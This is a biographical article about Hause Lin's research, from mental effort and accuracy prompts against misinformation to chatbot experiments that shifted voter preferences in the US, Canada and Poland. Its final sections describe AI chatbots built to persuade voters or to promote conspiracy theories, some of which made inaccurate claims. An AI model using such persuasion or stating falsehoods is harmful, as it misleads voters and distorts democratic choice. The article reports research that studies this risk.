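# Hause Lin: From the Psychology of Effort to Experiments on AI Persuasion

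## Training in Toronto and research on mental effort

Hause Lin is a cognitive scientist who trained in experimental psychology and now studies how artificial intelligence persuades people. Lin is first author of a December 2025 study in *Nature* in which conversations with AI chatbots shifted voters' preferences in three national elections. Lin's earlier research examined why people avoid mental effort and whether they can learn to value it.

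### Career

The public record of Lin's career is patchy and comes mostly from laboratory web pages. An undated profile for the user hauselin on the forum for PsychoPy, a program for building experiments, describes a psychology PhD student at the University of Toronto interested in self-control and decision making. Toronto's Decision Neuroscience Laboratory, which Cendri Hutcherson directs, lists Lin among its former graduate students, also without dates. Neither page gives a thesis title, a supervisor or a year for the doctorate. Judging only from co-authorship, the most likely supervisor is Michael Inzlicht, who runs the Work and Play Lab at the same university and co-wrote at least nine of the thirteen papers on Neurotree's *Hause Lin* page.

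A 2022 index entry lists Lin at the University of Regina, where the psychologist Gordon Pennycook then taught. Lin changed research subjects at about the same time. A computer science bibliography includes two 2022 preprints by Lin on attention and sharing on social media, and the events calendar of MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences lists a talk by Lin on misinformation on 25 April 2023. A February 2024 preprint gives Lin's affiliations as both MIT's Sloan School of Management and Cornell's psychology department.

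The Dana Center's *In Conversation*, an undated interview, introduces Lin as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT with David Rand, who studies misinformation and cooperation. Lin mentions ChatGPT, so the interview dates from the end of 2022 or later. Rand has since moved to Cornell. A March 2026 copy of the members' page for Rand's Human Cooperation Laboratory still lists Lin as a postdoctoral fellow, without naming a university. This is the latest dated evidence of Lin's position, and it does not establish where Lin works now.

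In the interview, Lin describes himself as "a computational neuroscientist with some background in social psychology" and says he has also worked with rats. The Toronto papers fit this description, as most of them use brain recordings or mathematical models of choice to study questions from social psychology, such as why self-control is hard.

### Why effort counts as a cost

Cognitive control is the ability to direct attention and action towards a goal despite habit or distraction. The usual laboratory example is the Stroop task, in which the word "red" appears in blue ink and the participant has to name the ink colour. People habitually read the word, so they answer more slowly when it conflicts with the colour. They also have to adjust their control as circumstances change. *Switching Between Cognitive Control States* (Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool, 2026) treats this switching as something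 people would rather avoid.

Avoidance of this sort is among the sturdier findings in the field. Kukkonen and colleagues (2025) describe two regularities: people find mental effort unpleasant and steer round it where they can, and they rarely exert it without an incentive. Together these turn effort into a decision, in which a person weighs what extra concentration would bring against what it costs. One influential model, the Expected Value of Control, writes the comparison as

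EVC(c) = Σ P(outcome | c) × value(outcome) − cost(c)

where c is an amount of control and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The person picks the c with the highest total. Suppose that concentrating harder raises the chance of a $2 bonus from 50% to 80%. The extra effort is then worth 60 cents on average, and the model predicts that the person will make it only if it feels less bad than losing 60 cents. The weak point is the last term. Nobody can observe the cost directly, so researchers infer it from the same choices that it has to explain.

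The model also has trouble explaining why people climb mountains for pleasure. In *The Effort Paradox*, Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) accepted that humans and other animals tend to avoid effort, but argued that effort can also add value. The same outcome can please people more because they worked for it, and they sometimes choose an activity because it is hard. This argument complicated the Expected Value of Control, which Amitai Shenhav had helped to formulate. Much of Lin's Toronto research falls between the two positions.

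### Conflict between now and later

People can feel torn between $20 today and a larger sum next month, even though this choice, unlike an inhibition task such as the Stroop, has no right answer. Lin, Blair Saunders, Hutcherson and Inzlicht used such choices in *Midfrontal theta and pupil dilation parametrically track subjective conflict (but also surprise)*, a *NeuroImage* study published online in 2017 and in print in 2018.

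Midfrontal theta is a rhythm of about four to eight cycles a second that electrodes pick up over the front and middle of the scalp. It strengthens when a person has to hold back a habitual response. Pupils widen with effort and arousal. Researchers had studied theta extensively in inhibition tasks but hardly at all elsewhere, so it was unclear whether the rhythm would also strengthen during a conflict between two things a person wants.

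To find out, the team had to vary conflict in small steps, so it used economic modelling to create eleven levels. In the usual formula, a reward A that arrives after D days feels worth A / (1 + kD) now, where k measures impatience. For someone with k = 0.02, $24 in ten days feels like $20 today, so conflict is highest when the immediate offer is $20. If the immediate offer is only $5, the conflict disappears.

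Both signals tracked the degree of conflict and correlated with each other. But they were also strongest when a choice was surprisingly easy, which the team had not expected. An easy choice involves no conflict, so a burst of theta or a wide pupil cannot by itself show that a person is torn. It may mark any event that calls for attention. The finding about surprise, which the paper's title puts in brackets, is arguably the more useful half of the result because it limits what can be inferred from these signals.

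A recording also can't show whether theta helps resolve conflict or only accompanies it. In *Modulating preferences during intertemporal choices through exogenous midfrontal transcranial alternating current stimulation*, Fusco, Scandola, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this by trying to drive the rhythm from outside. Participants chose between economic offers at low, medium and high conflict while receiving either sham stimulation or weak alternating current at theta or the faster gamma frequency. Each participant went through all the conditions, and the team preregistered its plan.

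### Does effort run out?

Many social psychologists used to think that exerting effort on one task might leave people with less for later ones. *Is Ego Depletion Real?* defines ego depletion as poorer performance on a self-control task after an earlier task that also demanded self-control, compared with a control group whose first task was easier. The textbook chapter *Experiments* describes a large replication with 2,141 participants that found no effect. It quotes the reaction of Inzlicht, a specialist in the topic who had contributed to the replication: "I feel like the ground is moving from underneath me". Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested the effect again in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. In their planned analysis, the two groups differed by 0.06 of a standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

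Between those two replications, Lin, Saunders, Friese and colleagues (2020) redesigned the experiment in *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution*. They ran four preregistered studies with 686 people, comparing each person's performance on a Stroop task after a demanding task and after an easy one. They made the demanding task hard enough that people clearly felt it. As well as looking at speed and errors, the team fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate is how fast the evidence builds, and the distance between the boundaries represents caution, or how much evidence a person needs before answering.

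The distinction matters because a lower boundary and a lower drift rate can produce the same error rate. With the noise and drift rate set to 1 and the boundary separation set to 2, the model gives 88% correct answers in an average decision time of 0.76 seconds. Reducing the boundary separation to 1.5, which represents a less careful person, lowers accuracy to 82% and decision time to 0.48 seconds. Reducing the drift rate to 0.75 instead, which represents a person who processes evidence more slowly, also lowers accuracy to 82% but raises decision time to 0.85 seconds.

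After hard work, Lin's participants became less careful. In a drift-diffusion model of their decisions, they required less evidence before responding (a lower boundary) but processed it no less efficiently (a drift rate that did not fall). Standard Stroop measures of inhibition also showed no change. These results fit poorly with the idea that effort uses up a limited supply of self-control. Participants seem to have kept the ability to control themselves but become less willing to use it, as one would expect under a theory that treats effort as something people try to avoid. Lin later applied the same kind of model to accuracy prompts, which are short reminders to consider whether content is true.

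### Paying people to try

The Work and Play Lab lists "Can people be taught to value hard work?" among its research questions and cites a paper by Lin, Andrew Westbrook, Frank Fan and Inzlicht, *An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort*, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. The idea behind the paper is older. Rats and children rewarded for a hard task later work harder at other things than those rewarded for an easy one, a tendency psychologists call learned industriousness. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) explains this tendency as conditioning, in which effort itself becomes rewarding if reward follows it often enough.

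This is difficult to test in adults because most rewards in life are for success rather than effort. Someone who earns money for correct answers may learn to like winning or to pick easy problems. Lin and colleagues therefore separated a reward for choosing the harder task from a reward for performing well. After the training, they stopped paying and let people choose again. If those rewarded for effort still picked the harder version of the same task, the training had transferred narrowly. Broader transfer would mean choosing the harder option in a different task that had never been rewarded.

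Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, describe the evidence as "limited" for the first kind of transfer and "mixed" for the second. They reran the analysis and reproduced the main claims on all eight hypotheses, though they found a few rounding errors in the reported intervals. They got the same results when they changed the starting assumptions of the Bayesian models. A statistical error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the findings, but the reanalysis used the original data, so it cannot show that new participants would behave the same way.

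Related studies have had mixed results. *The pleasure of effort* describes experiments that based rewards on cardiovascular signs of exertion, regardless of performance, which led people to take on more effort afterwards. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value* (2026), students did eight weeks of high-intensity exercise, with no reliable change in how much they valued physical effort, how their brains responded to exertion, or how hard they chose to work at another task. The exercise study does not refute Lin's result, because it tested exposure to physical effort rather than payment for mental effort. But taken together, these studies do not yet seem to establish a dependable way to make people like hard work.

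### When theories and tasks fit only each other

Lin had already written about a more general form of the question of whether training on one task carries over to another. *Promises and Perils of Experimentation* (Lin, Werner and Inzlicht, 2021) discusses what laboratory experiments are for.

A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so that the condition, rather than some earlier difference between the people, explains any difference in outcomes. The experiment has internal validity if it shows cause and effect within its own setting, and external validity if the result also holds outside that setting. An experiment can have internal validity without external validity, and Lin and colleagues argue that how much this matters depends on the experiment's purpose. A researcher who wants to test a theory needs only internal validity, because an artificial situation is a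 fair test of a theory that makes a prediction about it. External validity becomes necessary when the aim is to document a phenomenon, develop a theory or advise a government.

Problems arise when researchers shift from one purpose to another without noticing. Lin and colleagues call the result the mutual-internal-validity problem, which they say experimental economists recognised long before. An experiment produces an effect, and theorists build a theory to explain it. The theory then shapes the design of the next experiment, which tests the theory under conditions much like those that gave rise to it. After enough rounds, the theory and the experiments fit each other closely but have little to do with life outside the laboratory.

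The Stroop task, for example, reliably slows people down, so a theorist proposes that the brain detects conflict between responses and then applies control. If so, trials with more conflict should produce a larger brain signal. Experimenters build Stroop variants with more and less conflict, find the signal, and notice that it depends on the previous trial. The theorist adds a term for the previous trial, and somebody designs a variant to isolate that term. Every experiment may be impeccable, and the resulting theory can predict differences of a few hundredths of a second between types of coloured word, but it may still not help explain why one person sticks to a diet and another gives up.

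Inzlicht's group followed people over time and found that brain-signal measures of self-regulation did not predict how those people pursued their everyday goals (Saunders, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht, 2022).

Replication does not protect against this problem. The case for ego depletion collapsed when many laboratories ran the procedure and did not find the effect. The Stroop effect, however, would replicate every time, and each replication would make a theory built on it look more secure. Lin and colleagues instead recommend triangulation, in which researchers bring in ideas from other disciplines and check them against the world outside the laboratory, so that a theory is tested against something that was not designed around it.

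The argument is persuasive as a warning, but it is harder to use as a diagnosis, because when a laboratory measure fails to predict daily life, either the theory or the measure may be at fault. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020) attributed the weak correlations between behavioural tasks and questionnaires partly to the tasks' poor reliability. The Stroop task, for example, slows nearly everyone, so it demonstrates an effect well but ranks people poorly. A researcher who gets a null result from such a task cannot easily tell whether the theory or the measure is wrong. One way round this is to run the experiment where the behaviour normally happens, which was possible with Lin's next subject, the sharing of misinformation on social media.

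## Misinformation research with Gordon Pennycook and David Rand

When Lin began working with Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, they already had a theory of why false news spreads and had been publishing together on the subject since at least 2018. They argue that people often share false content because they are not thinking about accuracy at the time. Someone scrolling through a feed may share a post because it is funny or will annoy their opponents, without considering whether it is true. On this view, reminding such people to think about accuracy should help more than correcting them.

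The main evidence comes from *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), in which Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues found that a headline's truth had a large effect on how accurate people judged it to be, but little effect on whether they would share it. Most participants also said it was important to share only accurate news. In March 2023, MIT News described a related survey of 3,157 Americans, in which some were asked about accuracy, some about sharing, and some about both in varying order. Thinking about sharing made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

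Accuracy prompts are meant to correct this lapse of attention without checking any particular claim. In a typical experiment, people judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline and then say which other headlines they would share. By 2022, Pennycook and Rand had pooled 20 of the group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*.

### What a prompt changes

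Lin's first contribution was to ask whether the reminder makes people think for longer or think about something different for the same length of time. In *Thinking more or thinking differently*, Lin, Pennycook and Rand (2023) distinguished these possibilities with the drift-diffusion model that Lin had used in Toronto to study mental effort. In this model, thinking for longer means a greater distance between the two boundaries, while thinking more about accuracy means that the headline's truth has more influence on the drift rate.

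Response times distinguish the two, as they do in the Stroop task. If the noise is 1, the boundaries are 2 apart, and a false headline produces a drift of 0.2 away from sharing, the model predicts that a person will share it 40% of the time, after an average of 0.99 seconds. Doubling the drift lowers sharing to 31% and reduces the average time only slightly, to 0.95 seconds. Doubling the distance between the boundaries also lowers sharing to 31%, but it raises the average time to 3.8 seconds. If prompts worked by making people deliberate more, they should therefore slow people down a lot.

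A 2022 conference poster by Lin, Bear and colleagues, *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior*, summarises an analysis of six studies with 5,633 participants. People who saw a prompt didn't seem to deliberate more than the others, but they gave accuracy more weight in their decisions. This fits the inattention theory better than the common view that a prompt switches people from intuition to careful reasoning. However, all of these decisions were hypothetical, and the participants knew they were in an experiment.

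### Thirty-three million Facebook users

Lin had warned in 2021 that laboratory results may not hold outside the laboratory, and there were specific reasons to doubt that prompts would work on real platforms. A prompt reduces sharing only of content that people already think is inaccurate, and survey experiments mostly use blatantly false headlines. If the misinformation on real platforms is more plausible, or if the people who share it sincerely believe it, a prompt might have no effect.

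In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy prompts delivered as advertisements on Facebook and Twitter. Lin shares first authorship of the eleven-author preprint with Haritz Garro of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta's research team ran the Facebook experiment, and the academic team ran the Twitter experiments.

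The Facebook experiment took place in the United States from 19 January to 10 February 2023 and involved 33,043,471 users. About 350,000 of them had repeatedly shared posts that fact-checkers labelled as misinformation, a group Meta over-sampled. Meta randomly assigned users to a treatment or a control group. Over three weeks, it replaced an average of 3.2 ads per treated user with accuracy prompts, while the control group saw ordinary ads in the same slots. One group of treated users saw still images with tips for critical thinking, another saw nine-second videos urging people to check for accuracy, and a third saw a random choice of the tips, a poll about the importance of accuracy, or a message that 88% of Americans want the news they read online to be accurate.

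The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first prompt. Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative panel of users or its own classifier had flagged it. Among people who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment, the prompt reduced the proportion who shared any in that hour by 2.6%. It had no detectable effect on the other 93.5% of the sample.

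The 2.6% is a relative reduction. In absolute terms, the proportion of prior sharers who shared misinformation during the hour fell by only 0.057 percentage points (reported as 5.70 basis points), from 2.19% in the control group. Meta had to show the prompt to about 1,750 prior sharers to stop one of them from sharing misinformation in the next hour. Each group had about 1.06 million prior sharers, of whom 23,318 shared misinformation in the control group and 22,684 in the treatment group.

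An ordinary study is too small to detect an effect of this size. By the usual formula, an experiment needs about a million prior sharers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is roughly the number Meta had.

Two further results support the inattention theory. Sharing of other posts did not fall significantly, so the prompt probably did more than make people use Facebook less. In a follow-up survey, the share of users who remembered thinking about the accuracy of posts was 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points higher among treated users.

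But the effect was undetectable over the full three weeks. About 72.5% of prior sharers in both groups shared some misinformation during the campaign. One reminder a week is apparently too little to change what people do over that period.

### Three ads a day on Twitter

The Twitter experiments ran earlier, between October 2021 and April 2022, and used much more frequent reminders. The academic team bought ads that showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days, drawn from 50 silent videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. The main analysis covers 75,763 active users in three groups. The first had shared links to low-quality news sites, the second had posted hashtags connected with the 2022 trucker protest in Canada, and the third had tweeted about the "deep state".

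Users assigned to see the ads shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group, but only about 60% of them saw any ads. Assuming that the ads had no effect on users who never saw them, the estimated reduction among those who did is 6.3%. The paper's range of "3.7% to 6.3%" therefore combines two quantities, the effect of running the campaign and the effect of seeing the ads. The reduction did not shrink as the campaign went on, but the team did not analyse what users shared after the ads stopped.

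A fourth Twitter experiment covered 81,290 less active users who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently, and it found no effect. Pooling all four experiments gives a reduction of 0.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lin, Garro and colleagues argue that a prompt can't reduce sharing among people who weren't going to share anything, and the Facebook data show the same pattern in a far larger sample. That is a reasonable defence of reporting the active users separately, but the team decided how to pool the experiments only after collecting all the data, and it had not preregistered the first experiment. A preregistered measure, the fraction of each user's retweets that linked to low-quality sites, also showed no significant change.

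### How much prompts can do

The field effects were smaller than the 9% to 10% reduction in willingness to share false claims that survey experiments typically find. Lin, Garro and colleagues suggest that this may be because many users scroll past ads without reading them, errors in classifying posts dilute the measured effect, and control users have less to reshare when treated users share less. They also note that the median effect across more than 600 Facebook advertising experiments was a 5% increase in purchases and similar outcomes. The prompts therefore worked about as well as typical ads, whose effects are fairly small.

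Steve Rathje and others argued in 2022 that prompts have little or no effect on American conservatives. In Lin's Twitter samples, conservatives outnumbered liberals by about three to one, and Lin, Garro and colleagues found no significant difference in the prompts' effect between Republicans and Democrats. The two sides then worked together on *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, by Martel, Rathje and colleagues, which combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 different ways. Prompts improved the quality of people's sharing decisions in every analysis. This is good evidence that prompts have some effect, but the effect may still be weaker on conservatives.

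Other methods may work better. Hertwig and co-authors (2026) compared several interventions and found substantial benefits from warning labels and media literacy tips but "only subtle benefits" from accuracy prompts. The line between tips and prompts is blurry, though. Meta's prompts included tips for critical thinking, which had the smallest estimated effect of its three treatments (1.0%, against 3.4% for each of the others), although the difference could be due to chance. Another method, inoculation, teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques before they meet them. According to its title, a paper Lin co-wrote (listed among David Rand's 2024 publications) found that inoculation and accuracy prompts help people tell true from false "in combination but not alone".

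One advantage of prompts over labels is that nobody has to check the post first. Checking is hard on Facebook, where users posted about 1.7 million items a minute in 2022, and on encrypted services, where the platform cannot read the messages. It is less clear that ads are a sensible way to deliver prompts. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, used ads on X (formerly Twitter) to encourage 28,582 followers of health misinformation accounts to follow reliable sources. So few people clicked that the team judged the method not cost-effective. Their aim was different from Lin's, but the expense would be similar, and Lin, Garro and colleagues themselves suggest trying pop-ups or banners.

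The ads paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. The Kellogg School of Management, where co-author Nils Wernerfelt works, still listed no journal for it in August 2026, two and a half years after the preprint appeared.

### Ratings, moderators and hate speech

The Twitter results depend on a definition of low quality that Lin had helped to build. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared ratings of news sites from six expert sources. The sources mostly agreed about which sites were better, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.86, so the team estimated the missing ratings statistically and combined all the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 sites. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and the health site Natural News 0.00.

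Scores like these are practical for millions of tweets but crude, since a good site can publish a false story and a bad one can reprint an accurate news agency report. The Twitter analysis also counted any site scoring 0.70 or below as low quality, which includes Fox News (0.53) and MSNBC (0.59). The result held up reasonably well at other cut-offs, but it is safer to read it as a drop in links to weaker news sources than as a drop in false claims.

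Lin also tested accuracy prompts on professional content moderators, who see the same false claims again and again. Repetition makes a claim seem truer, a tendency called the illusory truth effect. For *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (2024), Lin, Savio and colleagues worked with TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting some headlines were. Later they judged 48.5% of those headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, those who first rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest did not later find the repeated false headlines more believable. Both experiments exposed moderators to the headlines in a single rating task, so the harm from months of moderation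 could be larger or smaller.

The most recent of these field experiments dealt with hate speech, and Lin had a smaller role in it. He managed the ad campaign for *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) and was one of the paper's eight authors. In an experiment with 73,136 X users who had engaged with ethnic hate, the team ran a 20-week campaign of video ads in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. Hate content fell by 2.5% among all users assigned to the campaign and by an estimated 5.5% among those who received an ad. About three quarters of the reduction lasted through the following four months.

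That is much more durable than any effect in the Facebook experiment. However, the users' total posting also fell, by 4.6%, so the campaign may have made people post less of everything. The reduction was not detectable among users whose posts had initially been the most hateful.

### Lin on platforms and policymakers

In the Dana Center interview, Lin traced the problem to advertising. Ads pay for "free" services such as email and search, so companies have a reason to keep people on their sites for as long as possible. Outrageous content is good at keeping them there, and fake news is often outrageous. Lin said that over the years people "have started to forget to think about accuracy" because accurate content is less engaging.

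If this is right, reminders treat a symptom. But Lin was optimistic about them in the interview, saying that a nudge of two or three seconds leads people to share more accurate content and that "you don't need a media literacy class". The field results published later are considerably more modest. To reach people's feeds, Lin's team also had to buy ads through the same advertising system that he blames for the problem.

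Lin responds to the problem of incentives by working with the companies. He described talking regularly with people at social media firms and recently traveling to Los Angeles to persuade TikTok to try some of the group's interventions. The ads study shows why this is useful, since only Meta could have run an experiment on 33 million Facebook users and classified everything they posted. But it also means that outsiders depend on the company for access and measurement.

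Lin also worried that there was too little public discussion of large language models and that policymakers "aren't even keeping up with the tech". He wanted policymakers to meet the people building these systems in front of an audience that could ask questions.

In 2024, Pennycook, Rand and Thomas Costello reported that conversations with an AI system could durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Lin later studied chatbots with Pennycook and Rand. By then he had spent several years running experiments large enough to detect small effects and comparing what people actually shared with what they said they would share.

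## The election experiments with chatbots

An accuracy prompt takes two or three seconds and contains no argument, whereas a chatbot can make dozens of arguments in a conversation and answer the particular objections a person raises. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a written conversation. Lin's best-known study tested whether these conversations can change how people intend to vote. It followed an experiment on conspiracy theories by three of his co-authors.

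### The conspiracy study

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which offered each person evidence against their own version of the theory. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, so a belief rated 80 out of 100 would fall to about 64. The effect was still present two months later and appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

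In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of a problem while the journal looks into it. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The three researchers had reported these faults to the journal themselves. In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues deposited in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of the original 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Those experiments are stronger support than the reanalysis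 because they don't depend on the faulty dataset.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, telling models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but they were much worse at promoting conspiracies when told to use only accurate information.

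An election is a harder test of persuasion because voters have heard the arguments for months, and evidence cannot simply correct a preference for one candidate as it could a factual error. Political scientists also had good reason to expect small effects. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

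### How the experiments worked

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* appeared in *Nature* on 4 December 2025. Lin is the first of its eight authors, and Pennycook and Rand are the senior ones. In *AI can change political opinions*, Petrova (2025) describes Lin as the team's leader, but Rand gave most of the interviews explaining the results to the public.

The American experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 with 2,306 US citizens, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Participants first rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 and said how likely they were to vote. They also wrote down reasons for their preference, which the team gave to the chatbot, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* The team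 then randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. Participant and chatbot exchanged three rounds of messages over about six minutes. Participants rated the candidates again immediately afterwards and once more over a month later.

Random assignment is particularly useful for that last rating, because Harris and Trump held their only televised debate in the intervening weeks. Both groups were exposed to the same campaign, so any remaining difference between them is probably due to the conversation.

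According to Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find*, the chatbot had two goals. One was to increase support for its candidate. The other was to make participants more likely to vote if they supported that candidate and less likely if they opposed the candidate. The team told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to deal thoughtfully with counterarguments, and to begin by gently acknowledging the participant's views.

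Trying to change votes just before a real election carries an ethical risk. According to Cornell University's press release, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2025), all participants knew they were talking to an AI and were fully debriefed, and the team randomised the direction of persuasion to avoid shifting opinion overall. The balance was imperfect because one chatbot was more persuasive than the other, but the sample was almost certainly too small to affect a national result.

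### Results in the United States

A chatbot that supported the participant's preferred candidate strengthened that preference only slightly. Shifts were larger among people who talked to a chatbot supporting the opposing candidate, but press accounts of these shifts conflict. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by almost four points and the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by about 2.3 points.

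This is almost certainly reversed. The Cornell release attributes the larger shift, 3.9 points, to the pro-Harris chatbot. So does Gabriela Czarnek, a co-author at Jagiellonian University in Poland, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

The smaller figure is less certain. Czarnek gave 2.3 points for the pro-Trump chatbot, but the figure in the Cornell release is 1.51. Waldron (2026) republished the text three months later, in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, with the same figure. Both figures refer to conversations about policy, so the topic doesn't explain the gap. They may come from different statistical estimates. The overall effect of 2 to 3 points that Vargiu and Nai report is compatible with either.

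Cornell describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This implies that an advertisement moved people by about one point, and that the pro-Trump chatbot was only about one and a half to two and a half times as effective. The comparison also favors the chatbot because six minutes of conversation is much more exposure than a 30-second advertisement.

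Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about personality, though the latter sometimes worked too. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, Myers and Rosenbluth describe a Trump supporter who discussed the candidates' trustworthiness with the pro-Harris chatbot. The chatbot brought up Harris's record in California, including the Bureau of Children's Justice she created, and the Trump Organization's $1.6 million fine for tax fraud. The supporter replied that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy".

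According to Gizmodo, the chatbots had little success at their second goal, making people more or less likely to vote. This is reassuring, because an unscrupulous campaign might use chatbots to discourage its opponents' supporters from voting if they were effective at it.

About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after a month. For Trump supporters who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, that would be about 1.3 points, slightly more than the immediate effect of an advertisement. Rand told the news agency AFP that social scientists rarely find any effect that lasts a month (The Star, *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). But this effect faded much faster than the one on conspiracy beliefs.

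### Canada, Poland and Massachusetts

The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians in the week before the April 2025 federal election, and with 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before the May 2025 presidential election. In Canada, the chatbots argued for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, a centrist liberal, or Karol Nawrocki, whom the right-wing Law and Justice party backed. In both countries, opposition voters moved by about 10 points, which Rand called "a shockingly large effect" in Cornell's release.

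The difference is surprising, because one would expect people to be harder to persuade in the last days of a campaign than two months before the vote. Rand told 404 Media that Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates, whereas Canadian campaigns begin only shortly before the election. People who have already heard most of the evidence will respond less to hearing it again. This explanation fits Carney, who had entered electoral politics only that year. It fits Poland less well, since Trzaskowski had already run for president in 2020, although Nawrocki was a newcomer. The explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because there are only three countries to compare and they differ in many other ways.

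A fourth experiment gives it some support. In Massachusetts, the team tested chatbots on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject on which few people have firm party loyalties. The chatbots changed opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian magazine, and Petrova reports a shift of nearly 15 points among sceptics who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure. For comparison, professionally produced video advertisements on policy issues move viewers by about 4.5 points. But only about 500 people took part, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. That is under a quarter of the American sample, so the margin of error would be about twice as wide, other things being equal.

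### Taking away the facts

To find out why the chatbots were persuasive, the researchers analyzed their use of 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. The chatbots used emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote less often, and these worked less well. These correlations could be misleading, because a chatbot may offer more evidence to people who ask for it, and those people may already be more open to persuasion.

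The team therefore ran a version in which the chatbot had the same goal but could not use facts and evidence. Its effect fell by more than half in Canada and, according to Science in Poland, by 78% in Poland, where an effect of ten points would shrink to about two. Because the researchers changed the instruction themselves, differences between participants cannot explain the drop.

The instruction may still have done more than remove facts. A chatbot forbidden to cite any evidence has to dodge direct questions, and people may distrust it for being evasive. The test shows that a persuasive chatbot needs to be free to use facts, but not that each additional fact makes it more persuasive.

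People may also defer to a chatbot because they see it as an authority. But a separate study in *PNAS Nexus*, mentioned in the Cornell release, found that chatbots' arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even among people who took the chatbot for a human expert. The arguments themselves seem to account for much of the effect.

Rand sees the results as evidence against a strong version of motivated reasoning, the idea that people ignore facts that conflict with their political identity. The results also fit Lin's earlier finding that people give accuracy more weight when something directs their attention to it. But in six minutes, participants could not easily check what the chatbot told them. The philosopher Adina Roskies made this point to Scientific American, warning that "people are swayed by apparent facts, regardless of their accuracy".

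### Which chatbots were less accurate

The team checked thousands of the chatbots' statements using another AI model, which they had validated against professional fact-checkers. Most of the statements were accurate. In all three countries, however, the chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent, although both had instructions to stick to facts. Petrova's two examples of such errors are claiming that a candidate had been consistent on an issue when the candidate had changed position, and crediting economic figures to the wrong administration.

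Conservatives often accuse fact-checkers of bias, and an AI fact-checker could itself be biased, so the researchers also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to judge the claims. The difference between the two sides remained. It is as much between right and centre as between right and left, since Carney and Trzaskowski are both usually described as centrists.

Rand and Czarnek both attribute the pattern to the text that models learn from. Earlier research found that right-leaning users share more inaccurate content online, and a model trained on the internet would pick this up. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiments couldn't test it because they didn't vary the training data. A chatbot might also start making inaccurate claims sooner if it has fewer accurate ones to make for its candidate.

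The chatbots' false claims do not appear to have made them more persuasive. Petrova reports that accuracy had no apparent relationship with persuasiveness, and in the American experiment the less accurate chatbot was also less persuasive. The lack of a relationship also means that voters did not penalise a chatbot for getting things wrong.

### From points to votes

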